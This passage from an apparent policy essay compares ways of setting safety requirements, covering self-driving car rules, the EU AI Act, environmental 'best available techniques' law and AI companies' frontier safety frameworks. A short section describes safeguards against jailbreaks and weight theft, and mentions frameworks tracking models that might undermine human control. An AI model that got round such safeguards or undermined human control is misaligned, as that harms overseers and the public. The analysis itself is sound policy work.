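Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 judges the safety of self-driving vehicles against that of human drivers instead of setting a failure rate. Before a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. In judging safety, the minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, these principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer with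 them than without them.

The government published a draft of the principles in its June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*. The law reform bodies had earlier considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. "Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents still thought it too low for machines. The government decided against a higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one that regulators could measure, and partly because it expected one to delay the safety benefits.

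The draft sets out ten principles rather than a numerical target. Most concern behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, and adapting to the road and the weather. A numerical target would be hard to apply, because British trials are too small to show a statistically reliable difference in crash rates, and crash statistics arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. The government's approach resembles negligence law more than aviation regulation, since it judges cars by whether they drive as a careful person would. The government believes that cars that behave this way will also crash less. That is plausible, but a car could pass every behavioural test and still fail in a way no human driver would, so the annual safety review the Act requires will be an important check.

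"Careful and competent" can be defined more precisely. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering a comparison with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, pointed out in its response to the government that averages can hide important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. The draft partly deals with this by requiring comparisons with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances.

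According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put a final statement before Parliament in 2027. For now, Britain has a legal standard but no approved principles for applying it.

International rules use the same benchmark. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. A week before the vote, the British government quoted a draft that required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) lists rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording among manufacturers' duties, and gives January 2027 as the starting date. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation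 for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China, the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan jointly developed one of the texts.

Under either set of rules, a badly designed car has to meet the same standard as a good one. The drawback is that, like the human benchmark in negligence claims, the standard does not rise as cars improve.

### The operational design domain

A car does not need to meet the standard everywhere, because its manufacturer can restrict where it drives itself. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as road types, speeds, areas and weather. In 2018, California permitted Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to test cars without a safety operator on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, by day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California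 Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). CBS News reported that Waymo's permitted area in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose until the state expanded it in November 2025.

The domain lets regulators take account of a system's ability without lowering the requirement. Let L(d) be the highest risk that a regulator accepts in situation d, and r(d, s) the risk that a system with safety competence s creates there. The system's domain is

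D(s) = {d : r(d, s) ≤ L(d)}.

As s rises, r usually falls and the domain grows, but L(d) stays the same. A weaker system may be allowed in fewer places, but people there get the same protection as they would from a better system. The hospital used this method when it kept B away from patients with kidney disease.

A system may need different precautions, as well as different limits, in different places. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it has to limit the force it uses, because it touches frail people who may move unexpectedly. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important precaution may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

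Somebody has to be able to detect the boundary. Britain's draft principles require a vehicle to recognise its limits and to have a plan for when it may exceed them. A manufacturer could write "no roadworks" into a car's domain, but this would protect nobody if the car could not detect them. B cannot apply a rule against dosing patients with kidney disease if it cannot identify them, so the hospital has to separate out those patients before using B. If neither the system nor its operator can detect a dangerous condition, the domain has to exclude every place where that condition might occur.

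### Waymo on the freeway

California imposed such an exclusion in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars continued to operate on surface streets.

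Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was returning to freeways by late July, Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. The company publishes its data and methods so other researchers can check them.

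This figure could not show whether the cars were fit for freeways. The human benchmark excludes freeway driving altogether. Even a benchmark that included it could hide a serious problem in one situation. Suppose that a car has 82% fewer crashes than people on 99% of its miles, but five times as many on the other 1%, and that the human crash rate is the same throughout. Its rate relative to people is

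0.99 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.23,

so it would still have 77% fewer crashes overall. The road workers in the remaining 1% would have little reason to find this reassuring.

Results also vary by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's crash rates with human drivers' over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that it was higher than the human rate in Austin. Waymo's own newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but a regulator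 there would want to know about both.

Waymo says it relies on a safety case, rather than its comparison of average crash rates, to establish what level of safety is reasonable. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Waymo prepares one before releasing new software.

The ban may cause some injuries, because some passengers will take human-driven cars on the freeway instead, and human drivers also hit road workers. Waymo's comparison has no freeway benchmark, so it cannot show whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes. But the DMV had good reason to act because Waymo had already tried to fix the problem and its cars had entered work zones again. To return to freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has restricted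 where the cars may drive without raising its requirements for city streets or lowering them for freeways.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the same principle to many more kinds of system. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws already require to be independently assessed for safety. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes marking exams, screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt. This exemption also depends on the task, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk category by making its system for screening job applicants less capable.

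Articles 8, 9 and 15 of the Act contain most of the relevant requirements. Article 8 requires high-risk systems to comply with the Act's technical requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout a system's life. The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

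These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment postponing them had taken effect that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Pouget and Zuhdi had warned in 2024 that these standards were immature, which could make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent.

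### What counts as "appropriate"

These phrases are vague enough that a system's capability could still affect the requirement. Article 15 does not specify what a level of accuracy has to be appropriate to. B's vendor could argue that 8 harmful orders per 10,000 is appropriate for a small, cheap language model, which would bring back the "each system's own best" rule. The better reading is that accuracy has to be appropriate to the purpose, since Article 8 ties compliance to the intended purpose and Article 9 does the same for test thresholds. A and B would then need the same accuracy because they do the same job.

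Inspectors enforcing the duty to state accuracy can easily check whether B performs as well as its instructions claim, but deciding whether that performance is good enough is much harder. If inspectors settled for the easier check, B's vendor could comply by honestly declaring a poor result. That would inform the hospital but not the patients, who do not read the instructions for dosing software.

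The "state of the art" does depend on capability, but on that of the whole field. In product safety the phrase usually means generally accepted good practice, which may be well short of the most advanced. A single weak system does not lower this standard, so B's vendor gains nothing from B's faults. But if every vendor's dosing agent overlooked kidney disease, the state of the art might not require any of them to recognise it. Article 9 of the Act guards against this by also requiring the remaining risk to be acceptable, so a system should not be able to comply just by matching a field that is too dangerous for the task.

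Whether this safeguard works depends on who decides what is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi note that the Act leaves the provider to judge the level of risk and choose suitable measures. For most of the listed uses, providers also assess their own compliance. This discretion seems a bigger danger than the Act's wording, because a lenient provider could set a lenient threshold for its own weak system even though the law ties thresholds to the system's purpose.

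Detailed standards could reduce it. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how the European Commission regulates medical tests for infections such as HIV by specifying how many experiments a manufacturer must run, whether experts or laypeople should carry out the test, what they should record, and what results the test must achieve. They suggest that the Commission could also set thresholds for discrimination. For example, a consistent 20% gap between groups' scores might trigger an investigation of a system that evaluates employees, while the threshold would be much lower for a system that controls access to medical care. These thresholds would vary with d and not with the system.

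The European standards bodies have been reluctant to set limits on harms such as discrimination because they feel they lack both the expertise and the authority to interpret people's rights. This reluctance is reasonable, but if nobody with the authority sets a limit, each company will set its own.

### Objections to a fixed minimum

Fixed requirements can be expensive to meet, and much of the expense is in proving compliance. The FAA expects even a small modification to an aircraft to include an assessment of its effect on the original safety analysis. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering concentrates on the decision to deploy a system, while AI developers update their models much faster. If the model behind a dosing agent changed every month, a full assessment each time might cost more than the agent saved. A regulator could reasonably require less retesting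 for minor changes if it had evidence that they were minor. That would make compliance cheaper to prove without changing the limit on harmful orders.

Small developers suffer most from this cost. If an assessment costs $2 million, a vendor whose agent writes 10 million orders pays 20 cents per order, while one whose agent writes 100,000 pays $20. Pouget and Zuhdi believe that unclear rules and compliance costs under the EU's data protection law disproportionately harmed small and medium-sized companies, and they want the EU to avoid repeating this.

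This is a strong reason to help small developers but a weak reason to let them sell more dangerous systems, because an overdose harms a patient just as much when the vendor is small. Governments can subsidise testing, provide shared test data and write clearer standards. The AI Act already lets small companies supply simplified technical documentation. A small vendor can also start in a narrow domain, such as one hospital department, where it needs less evidence. These measures will not remove the whole disadvantage, and some small firms will still leave the market. That is probably acceptable for systems that can kill people, but for less serious harms the limit should be more lenient for all developers.

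A fixed minimum can also keep out systems that would do more good than harm. Suppose a self-driving car is 20% safer than the average driver but not as safe as a careful one. Britain's standard would exclude it, although crashes would fall if it replaced average drivers. This is the most difficult objection, because excluding the car would leave real people injured, even though nobody can identify them. The British government had a similar concern when it declined to set a standard higher than "careful and competent".

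As with the hypothetical ban on AI dosing, the remedy is to revise the limit for every system rather than exempt one weak car. The regulator might also allow the car on the roads where it matches a careful driver, or with a person supervising it. The benefit depends on which drivers the car replaces, since crashes could increase if it mostly replaced careful professionals.

A strict standard may help good systems spread faster. According to the consultation paper, a study by DG Cities, a British urban innovation company, found that public support for self-driving vehicles could rise significantly if they were safer than careful and competent drivers. Survey answers do not always predict what people will accept, so this is only modest evidence. A few bad accidents involving weak systems could also plausibly set back the whole industry.

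The last objection is that a general-purpose model has no single deployment situation. The same language model may write poems, screen job applicants and advise on drug doses, so its developer cannot know which d applies. Car component suppliers face a similar problem, because ISO 26262 lets them analyse a component before anyone has decided which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle or some other arrangement. The supplier has to consider every possibility, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

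For most harms, the requirement can apply once somebody puts the model to a specific use. A vendor that builds a dosing agent on a general-purpose model can test the finished agent against the limit for that use. But safety engineers usually need to see how a system works, and the vendor may know little about how the developer trained the model or what the next update will change. The vendor needs that information from the developer, and the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models partly address this.

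Some dangers exist before anyone has decided how to use a model, such as the danger that it could help someone make a biological weapon. A requirement of the form R(d) cannot deal with this danger, because the person making the weapon will not apply for approval. Regulators therefore also need rules that depend on the model's hazardous capability.

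## Best available techniques: requirements set by what the best performers achieve

A regulator that cannot decide how much risk is acceptable can require other firms to match what the safest ones already achieve. Environmental law has long done this, usually calling the standard "best available techniques" or "best available technology". The benchmark class is an industry or its best performers, so a badly designed plant should have little influence on its own obligations, though how little depends on the details of the rule, especially its exceptions.

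### What "best", "available" and "techniques" mean

The European Union's main law on industrial pollution is *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive and amended in 2024. It defines each word of "best available techniques" separately. "Techniques" covers both the technology and the way people design, build, maintain, operate and decommission a plant. The "best" techniques are the most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate. A technique is "available" if it has been developed at a scale that allows its use "in the relevant industrial sector", under economically and technically viable conditions.

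Regulators therefore judge availability for the sector rather than for each plant. If power stations in general can afford scrubbers, which wash sulphur dioxide out of flue gas, then scrubbers are available, even if one owner built a plant without room for them. The definition also requires a technique to be "reasonably accessible to the operator", but this seems to concern whether the operator can obtain the technique, not whether its plant is good enough to use it.

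Under a similar rule for dosing agents, a connection to patients' blood tests would count as available if vendors could generally add one at reasonable cost, whether or not B had one.

### From a reference document to one plant's limit

For sulphur dioxide from a large coal-fired power station, the process has four steps:

1. The European Commission organises an exchange of information among governments, industry and environmental groups about what plants emit and which techniques they use. It publishes the results in a reference document for the sector.
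2. The Commission adopts the document's conclusions as a binding decision, which gives the range of emissions that plants achieve with the best techniques. For large existing boilers that burn pulverised coal, the range is 10 to 130 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas, averaged over a year.
3. The plant's operator assesses the whole range, including whether it could meet the strictest end, and demonstrates the best overall performance the plant can achieve.
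4. The national authority sets the strictest limit that the plant can achieve with these techniques. It has four years from the decision to update the permit and make sure that the plant complies.

If one plant can cut its emissions to 60 milligrams and another to 130, those will be their limits. A third plant that cannot get below 300 must still meet 130, unless it qualifies for an exception. The authority is not allowed to require a particular scrubber, so this is an outcome requirement, although its level is based on what known precautions achieve.

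Within the range, the plant's own ability does affect the limit, and a better plant gets a stricter one. American negligence law treats unusually skilled people in much the same way and has the same drawback. An owner who invests in a plant capable of 20 may no longer be allowed to emit 60, and any operator has a reason to understate what its plant can do.

EURACOAL (2022), the European coal industry's association, objected to a proposal to set limits at the strictest end of the range because it expected them to burden many operators and drive industry out of Europe. The final text is milder, since it requires the strictest limit each plant can achieve.

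### Exceptions for particular plants

An authority may set a limit above the range if the plant's location, local environment or "technical characteristics" would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. Allowing for technical characteristics means that a poor design can help a plant qualify for a looser limit, because adding a scrubber is expensive at a station built without room for one.

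For years it was unclear how large a cost had to be to justify an exception. A survey suggested that environmental regulators needed to work out together what counted as a "disproportionate cost", and this led their network, IMPEL, to produce *Implementing derogations from BAT AELs* (2014). The European Commission (2022) considered time limits and a standard method of assessment before proposing the latest reforms.

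The amended directive is much more specific. Authorities must compare costs and benefits in money, check the operator's figures against other sources and leave out wider social and economic costs. They must also publish their reasons and reassess each exception at least every four years. An exception may not cause significant pollution, put air quality standards at risk or allow emissions above the fixed limits in the directive's annexes. For a large, older coal plant, that limit is 200 milligrams, however strong the plant's case for an exception.

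A dispute over Maritsa East 2, a Bulgarian power station that burns high-sulphur brown coal, shows how much a small difference in a required removal rate can affect emissions. *Pollution is in the details* (Bruno, 2023) reports that the best-techniques standard was to remove 98.32% of the sulphur, while the plant's 2018 permit required 97% from some units and 97.5% from others. Removing 97% leaves 3% of the sulphur in the gas, which is 79% more than the 1.68% left under the standard. ClientEarth's *EU Court ruling “watershed moment” for coal-heavy regions* (2023), a press release from a group that supported the legal challenge, describes the permit as indefinite permission to emit almost double the legal amount.

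In March 2023, in a case about a Bulgarian thermal power plant, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must refuse an exception from pollution limits if it could contribute to a breach of air quality standards, according to SeeNews' *Bulgaria should not have granted TPP derogation from air pollution norms*. The plant's technical difficulties could not outweigh the existing air pollution nearby. That August, ClientEarth (2023) reported that Bulgaria's supreme administrative court had largely accepted the argument and sent the matter back to a regional court, leaving the exception's fate undecided more than four years after the authorities granted it.

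### The best-performing 12%

For hazardous air pollutants, such as suspected carcinogens, the US Clean Air Act has set the benchmark by formula since 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) standard for existing sources must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of them, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources. A new source must match the best-controlled similar source. The EPA may not relax these minimums, or "floors", because of cost. It considers cost only when deciding whether to set a stricter standard.

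In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the floor must reflect what the best performers actually achieve. The court rejected the EPA's argument that a floor had to be achievable by every source that used the right technology. Under this rule, a plant cannot lower its obligations by showing that it cannot meet them.

Suppose that a regulator applied the same formula to 50 dosing agents. The best 12% are six agents, and they let 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 harmful orders per 10,000 reach patients. The limit for existing agents is

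(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83.

Agent B would still comply with the 90% review from the earlier example, which lets 0.8 through. As a new product, it would have to match 0.5, so the pharmacists would need to catch 93.75%. B's own record doesn't affect either figure, whereas under Diamantis's combined injury rate it slightly loosened B's benchmark.

Using a percentage also has a weakness, because bad agents entering the market can raise the limit. If 50 more agents entered, all of them bad, the best 12% would be twelve agents instead of six. If the next six averaged 2.0, the limit would rise to about 1.42, even though no existing agent had become worse. A regulator could prevent this by never letting the limit rise.

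Averaging the best five performers is a bigger problem in small industries. If only six dosing agents existed, with rates of 0.5, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, the best five would average 4.5, nine times the best agent's rate. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so an average of the best five might cover most of the industry.

The EPA can also set separate standards for different classes, types and sizes of source. This makes sense when plants do different jobs, but it gives every industry a reason to ask for its own category. A category for "low-cost dosing agents" would have the same effect as the category of "amateurish driving" that Goh warned about in negligence law.

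### Old plants and case-by-case limits

American rules for common pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide, are less uniform because they depend on whether a plant is new and whether the air around it meets national standards. Morag-Levine compares these rules with Europe's in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards in American and European Air Pollution Law*.

| Plant | Air meets national standards | Air does not |
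|---|---|---|
| New or modified major source | "Best available" control, decided case by case | Lowest emission rate that any state's plan requires or any similar plant achieves |
| Existing source | No additional controls | "Reasonably available" control |

New plants in listed industries must also meet a uniform national minimum. It requires only what regulators can show to be achievable across the whole industry, and an EPA official called it the "least common denominator" in 1987.

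The case-by-case rule worked badly at first. Applicants chose their own control technology, and a state that wanted something stricter had to justify it. States did little, and limits ended up at or near the national minimum. In 1987 the EPA reversed the burden, so applicants had to use the most stringent technology available or show why they could not. The legal standard was "best available" both before and after the change. B's vendor would much prefer the earlier procedure, under which the hospital regulator would have to prove that B could do better.

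Lighter rules for old plants have a reasonable justification, since fitting a scrubber to an existing station usually costs more than designing one into a new one. But they also give owners a reason to keep dirty plants running. Morag-Levine contrasts this with Europe, where she finds that the same limits apply to new and existing plants on different timetables. Her account is a little too simple, because the directive's fixed sulphur dioxide limit for the largest coal plants is 200 milligrams for older plants and 150 for newer ones. Some plants with permits from before November 2002 may emit 800 if they run no more than 1,500 hours a year.

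The argument for protecting old plants is weaker for software, because a hospital can replace a dosing agent much more cheaply than a utility can replace a power station. If strict rules covered only new agents, B's vendor would have a reason to keep selling B unchanged.

### The factory in the desert

Morag-Levine traces the American preference for local variation to English law. Britain's nineteenth-century Alkali Act required factories to use the "best practicable means" to keep noxious gases out of the air. In 1872 the first chief inspector asked why a manufacturer in a deserted area should face the same rule as one in a crowded street. Almost a century later Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on America's clean air laws, objected to treating plants in New York and Death Valley alike. In continental Europe, by contrast, an 1810 French decree protected chemical manufacturers from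 removal if they installed pollution controls, and this permit system spread to Germany and elsewhere.

A rule can be lenient in the desert and still be a fixed requirement, because location is part of the deployment situation. It stops being fixed when "practicable" also depends on how well a particular factory is built.

European law has used both versions. Under British influence, a 1996 directive made a plant's technical characteristics and location part of the definition of "best available techniques". In 2004 the European Parliament complained of "remarkable variations" in how countries applied it. The 2010 directive made each sector's conclusions binding and moved local and technical factors into the exceptions. This change matters because an authority has to explain an exception, whereas it can interpret a flexible definition leniently without appearing to depart from the rule.

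Morag-Levine does not argue that uniform standards are better, and she presents legal tradition as one influence among several. Critics such as Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart have argued that uniform standards waste billions of dollars by ignoring differences in the cost and effects of pollution control. Their point about effects is good, because smoke does less harm where few people breathe it, but differences in cost would not justify a lighter rule for B.

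### What a version for AI would need

A regulator would first need to define the benchmark class by the task rather than the technology. The class should probably include combinations, such as an agent working with a pharmacist, because patients experience the combined result.

The regulator would also need to know how the best performers get their results. It could set an outcome limit from the results alone, but it couldn't judge whether a technique is available to the rest of the sector without knowing what the technique is. EU plants supply data on emissions, techniques and costs, and the Commission anonymizes commercially sensitive information before most participants see it. That may work for hundreds of power stations, but with five leading AI developers, competitors could often guess whose method they were reading about. The directive also allows limited sharing of identifiable information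 under confidentiality agreements, which seems a better model for AI.

Measurement would be harder too. Large combustion plants generally have to measure sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust continuously. Nobody has a comparable instrument for harmful drug orders, let alone for a chatbot's effects on its users.

The update cycle would have to be much faster for AI. The EU aims to review each reference document every eight years, and plants then have up to four years to comply, so a technique that just misses one review could wait about twelve years to become mandatory. AI models change so quickly that a twelve-year-old benchmark would be useless, and even a two-year-old one might be lenient. Reform of the EU system is also late. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the amended directive into national law, but *Bruselas abre expediente a los 27 por retrasar las normas de emisiones*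 (Sandra M.G., 2026) reports that none had fully done so and that the Commission opened proceedings against all 27.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding more specific rules as regulators learn. They argue that many safety practices for advanced AI are still immature, that detailed rules date quickly, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. A duty to use the best available safeguards could be one such principle. But the EPA's experience with case-by-case limits suggests that developers would need to bear the burden of proof from the start, because regulators' lack of information would otherwise favour weak safeguards.

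Small vendors might need more time to comply, and a later deadline is safer than a permanently lower standard. In October 2026 the Commission adopted one set of operating rules for large pig and poultry farms, with starting dates between 2030 and 2032 depending on farm size, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032* (2026).

### "State of the art" in the EU's code of practice

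The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to such a rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and evaluations that are at least state of the art. The code distinguishes this from best practice, by which it means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and reducing serious risks. The state of the art lies beyond that, at the forefront of research, governance and technology. This is a demanding benchmark, and stricter than the usual meaning of the phrase in product safety. An industry cannot lower it by agreeing on mediocre methods. (Anthropic's own safety policy also takes some account of competitors' better mitigations.)

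However, the benchmark applies mainly to methods. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could use the best available tests and still accept a high level of risk. The code also has no equivalent of the EU's emission ranges. Without published figures for what the leading developers achieve, a regulator would struggle to show that a company had fallen behind.

### The state-of-knowledge defence

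The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive uses a similar benchmark in one of its defences. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defective products unless they prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states have some freedom to exclude this defence.

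"Objective" means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the manufacturer had it. The Court of Justice read the previous directive the same way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), holding that the test is not limited to the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry. B's vendor could not rely on its own ignorance, or on that of other vendors, if accessible research had already described the problem. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, as it often does with software through updates, the relevant period continues after the sale too. The benchmark therefore rises as knowledge advances, without any change to the law.

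The defence covers only defects that no one could discover, so it does not cover a known defect that no one could fix. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court considered patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The court held that the defence was not available once the risk was known. B's vendor is in a similar position because it can foresee that some orders will be harmful.

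A patient still has to show that B is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. A would therefore be useful evidence of what vendors can do, but its performance would not be the legal minimum.

### When the best performer is unsafe

The main weakness of all these benchmarks is that the best performer may still be dangerous. Suppose every vendor ignores kidney disease, and the best agent on the market writes 6 harmful orders per 10,000 while doctors write 5. A rule based on the best performer would approve an agent that was worse than the doctors it replaced. In Learned Hand's tug case, a whole trade had neglected a cheap precaution that already existed, but here the safer technique may not exist yet.

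Environmental law deals with this by adding a limit based on harm. Under the EU directive, if the best available techniques are not enough to meet an air or water quality standard, the permit must contain further measures. The US rules for hazardous pollutants likewise add controls where too much health risk remains. With b for the sector's benchmark, L(d) for the limit that the situation demands and r for the risk that remains, the combined rule is

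r ≤ the lower of b and L(d).

In the market of 50 dosing agents, the benchmark b is 0.83, which is below the hospital's limit of 1, so the benchmark applies. In the market where everyone ignores kidney disease, b rises to 6, so the hospital's limit applies instead.

The history of hazardous pollutants also suggests that a limit based on harm is not enough, because a regulator may protect nobody while it tries to prove what level of harm is acceptable. From 1970 the EPA had to set standards that protected health with "an ample margin of safety". Morag-Levine notes that by 1990 the agency had listed only eight pollutants and regulated seven. Congress then switched to standards based on the best performers and applied them to 189 pollutants.

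If no existing system can meet L(d), the limit is "technology-forcing", meaning that it requires companies to develop something new. The US Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976). The EPA had approved Missouri's plan for meeting the national air quality standards, which limited sulphur dioxide from power stations. A St Louis utility argued that it could not comply, for technological and economic reasons. The Court unanimously held that the EPA could not reject a state's plan on those grounds, because Congress had deliberately set requirements that might look infeasible at the time. Muskie had told the Senate that its first responsibility was to establish what health required, without being limited by what seemed feasible.

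Technology-forcing has had mixed results. The same 1970 law required new cars to emit about 90% less of several pollutants. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, although the government postponed the full limits. Many regions missed their deadlines for clean air, and Congress revised the law in 1977. The Supreme Court also left room for leniency, since a company could still argue to the state that a requirement was infeasible and ask for a variance, a temporary exemption from the plan.

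The approach may suit AI dosing better than electricity, because hospitals can keep using doctors until an agent meets the limit, while a city cannot easily do without its power stations. But it works only if vendors believe the regulator will keep their agents out of hospitals until they meet the limit. If B's vendor expects a variance, it has little reason to spend money on a safer agent.

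## Frontier safety frameworks: requirements that rise with dangerous capability

Several AI companies have written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that require more safeguards as a model's hazardous capability rises. They did so because rules based on where people use a system cannot deal with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

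### If a model can do this, then these safeguards are due

Each framework has an if-then structure. The company describes a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and specifies the safeguards that are due if it has. With T for the threshold,

if h ≥ T, then the safeguards for T are due.

This rule does not include safety competence, s. It sets the same requirements for a model that makes frequent mistakes as for one that makes very few, if both could help someone do the same amount of damage.

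Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists "forcing functions" as an original goal, meaning that a company that has publicly tied its next model to certain safeguards has a strong reason to get them ready in time.

### One threshold in detail

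Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. One concerns "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, roughly those of known kinds. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, where the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage.

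A higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed either threshold by weighing all the evidence, not by a fixed test. Early versions of its policy included some specific testing rules, such as a sixfold safety buffer between the models tested and the threshold, but Anthropic dropped them in October 2024 because methods were changing too fast. It first turned on the safeguards for this kind of danger in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, when it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. This caution is sensible because tests can understate what a model can do.

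For models over the non-novel threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a package of safeguards it calls ASL-3 (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). The package includes:

- classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model and block them;
- access controls, with exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users;
- "red-teaming", in which testers attack the safeguards, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's restrictions);
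- security controls that make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Alongside this plan, Anthropic recommends a standard for the whole industry, under which each developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model.

Anthropic's own plan is mostly a precaution requirement, while the recommendation is closer to an outcome requirement. With the same classifiers, a model more vulnerable to simple jailbreaks would pose more risk, but only the recommendation would require its developer to do more. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation at this threshold but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers adapt.

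Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report, which must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy has no numerical limit comparable to aviation's one in a billion flight hours, so Anthropic decides how much remaining risk is too much.

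### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For example, it could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat, a threshold close to Anthropic's non-novel one. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm.

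The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also has a more exploratory category for models that might undermine human control.

| Framework | What triggers duties | What happens if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Any of four thresholds, one of which also depends on use | The company promises a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
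| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | No deployment at High; no further development at Critical |
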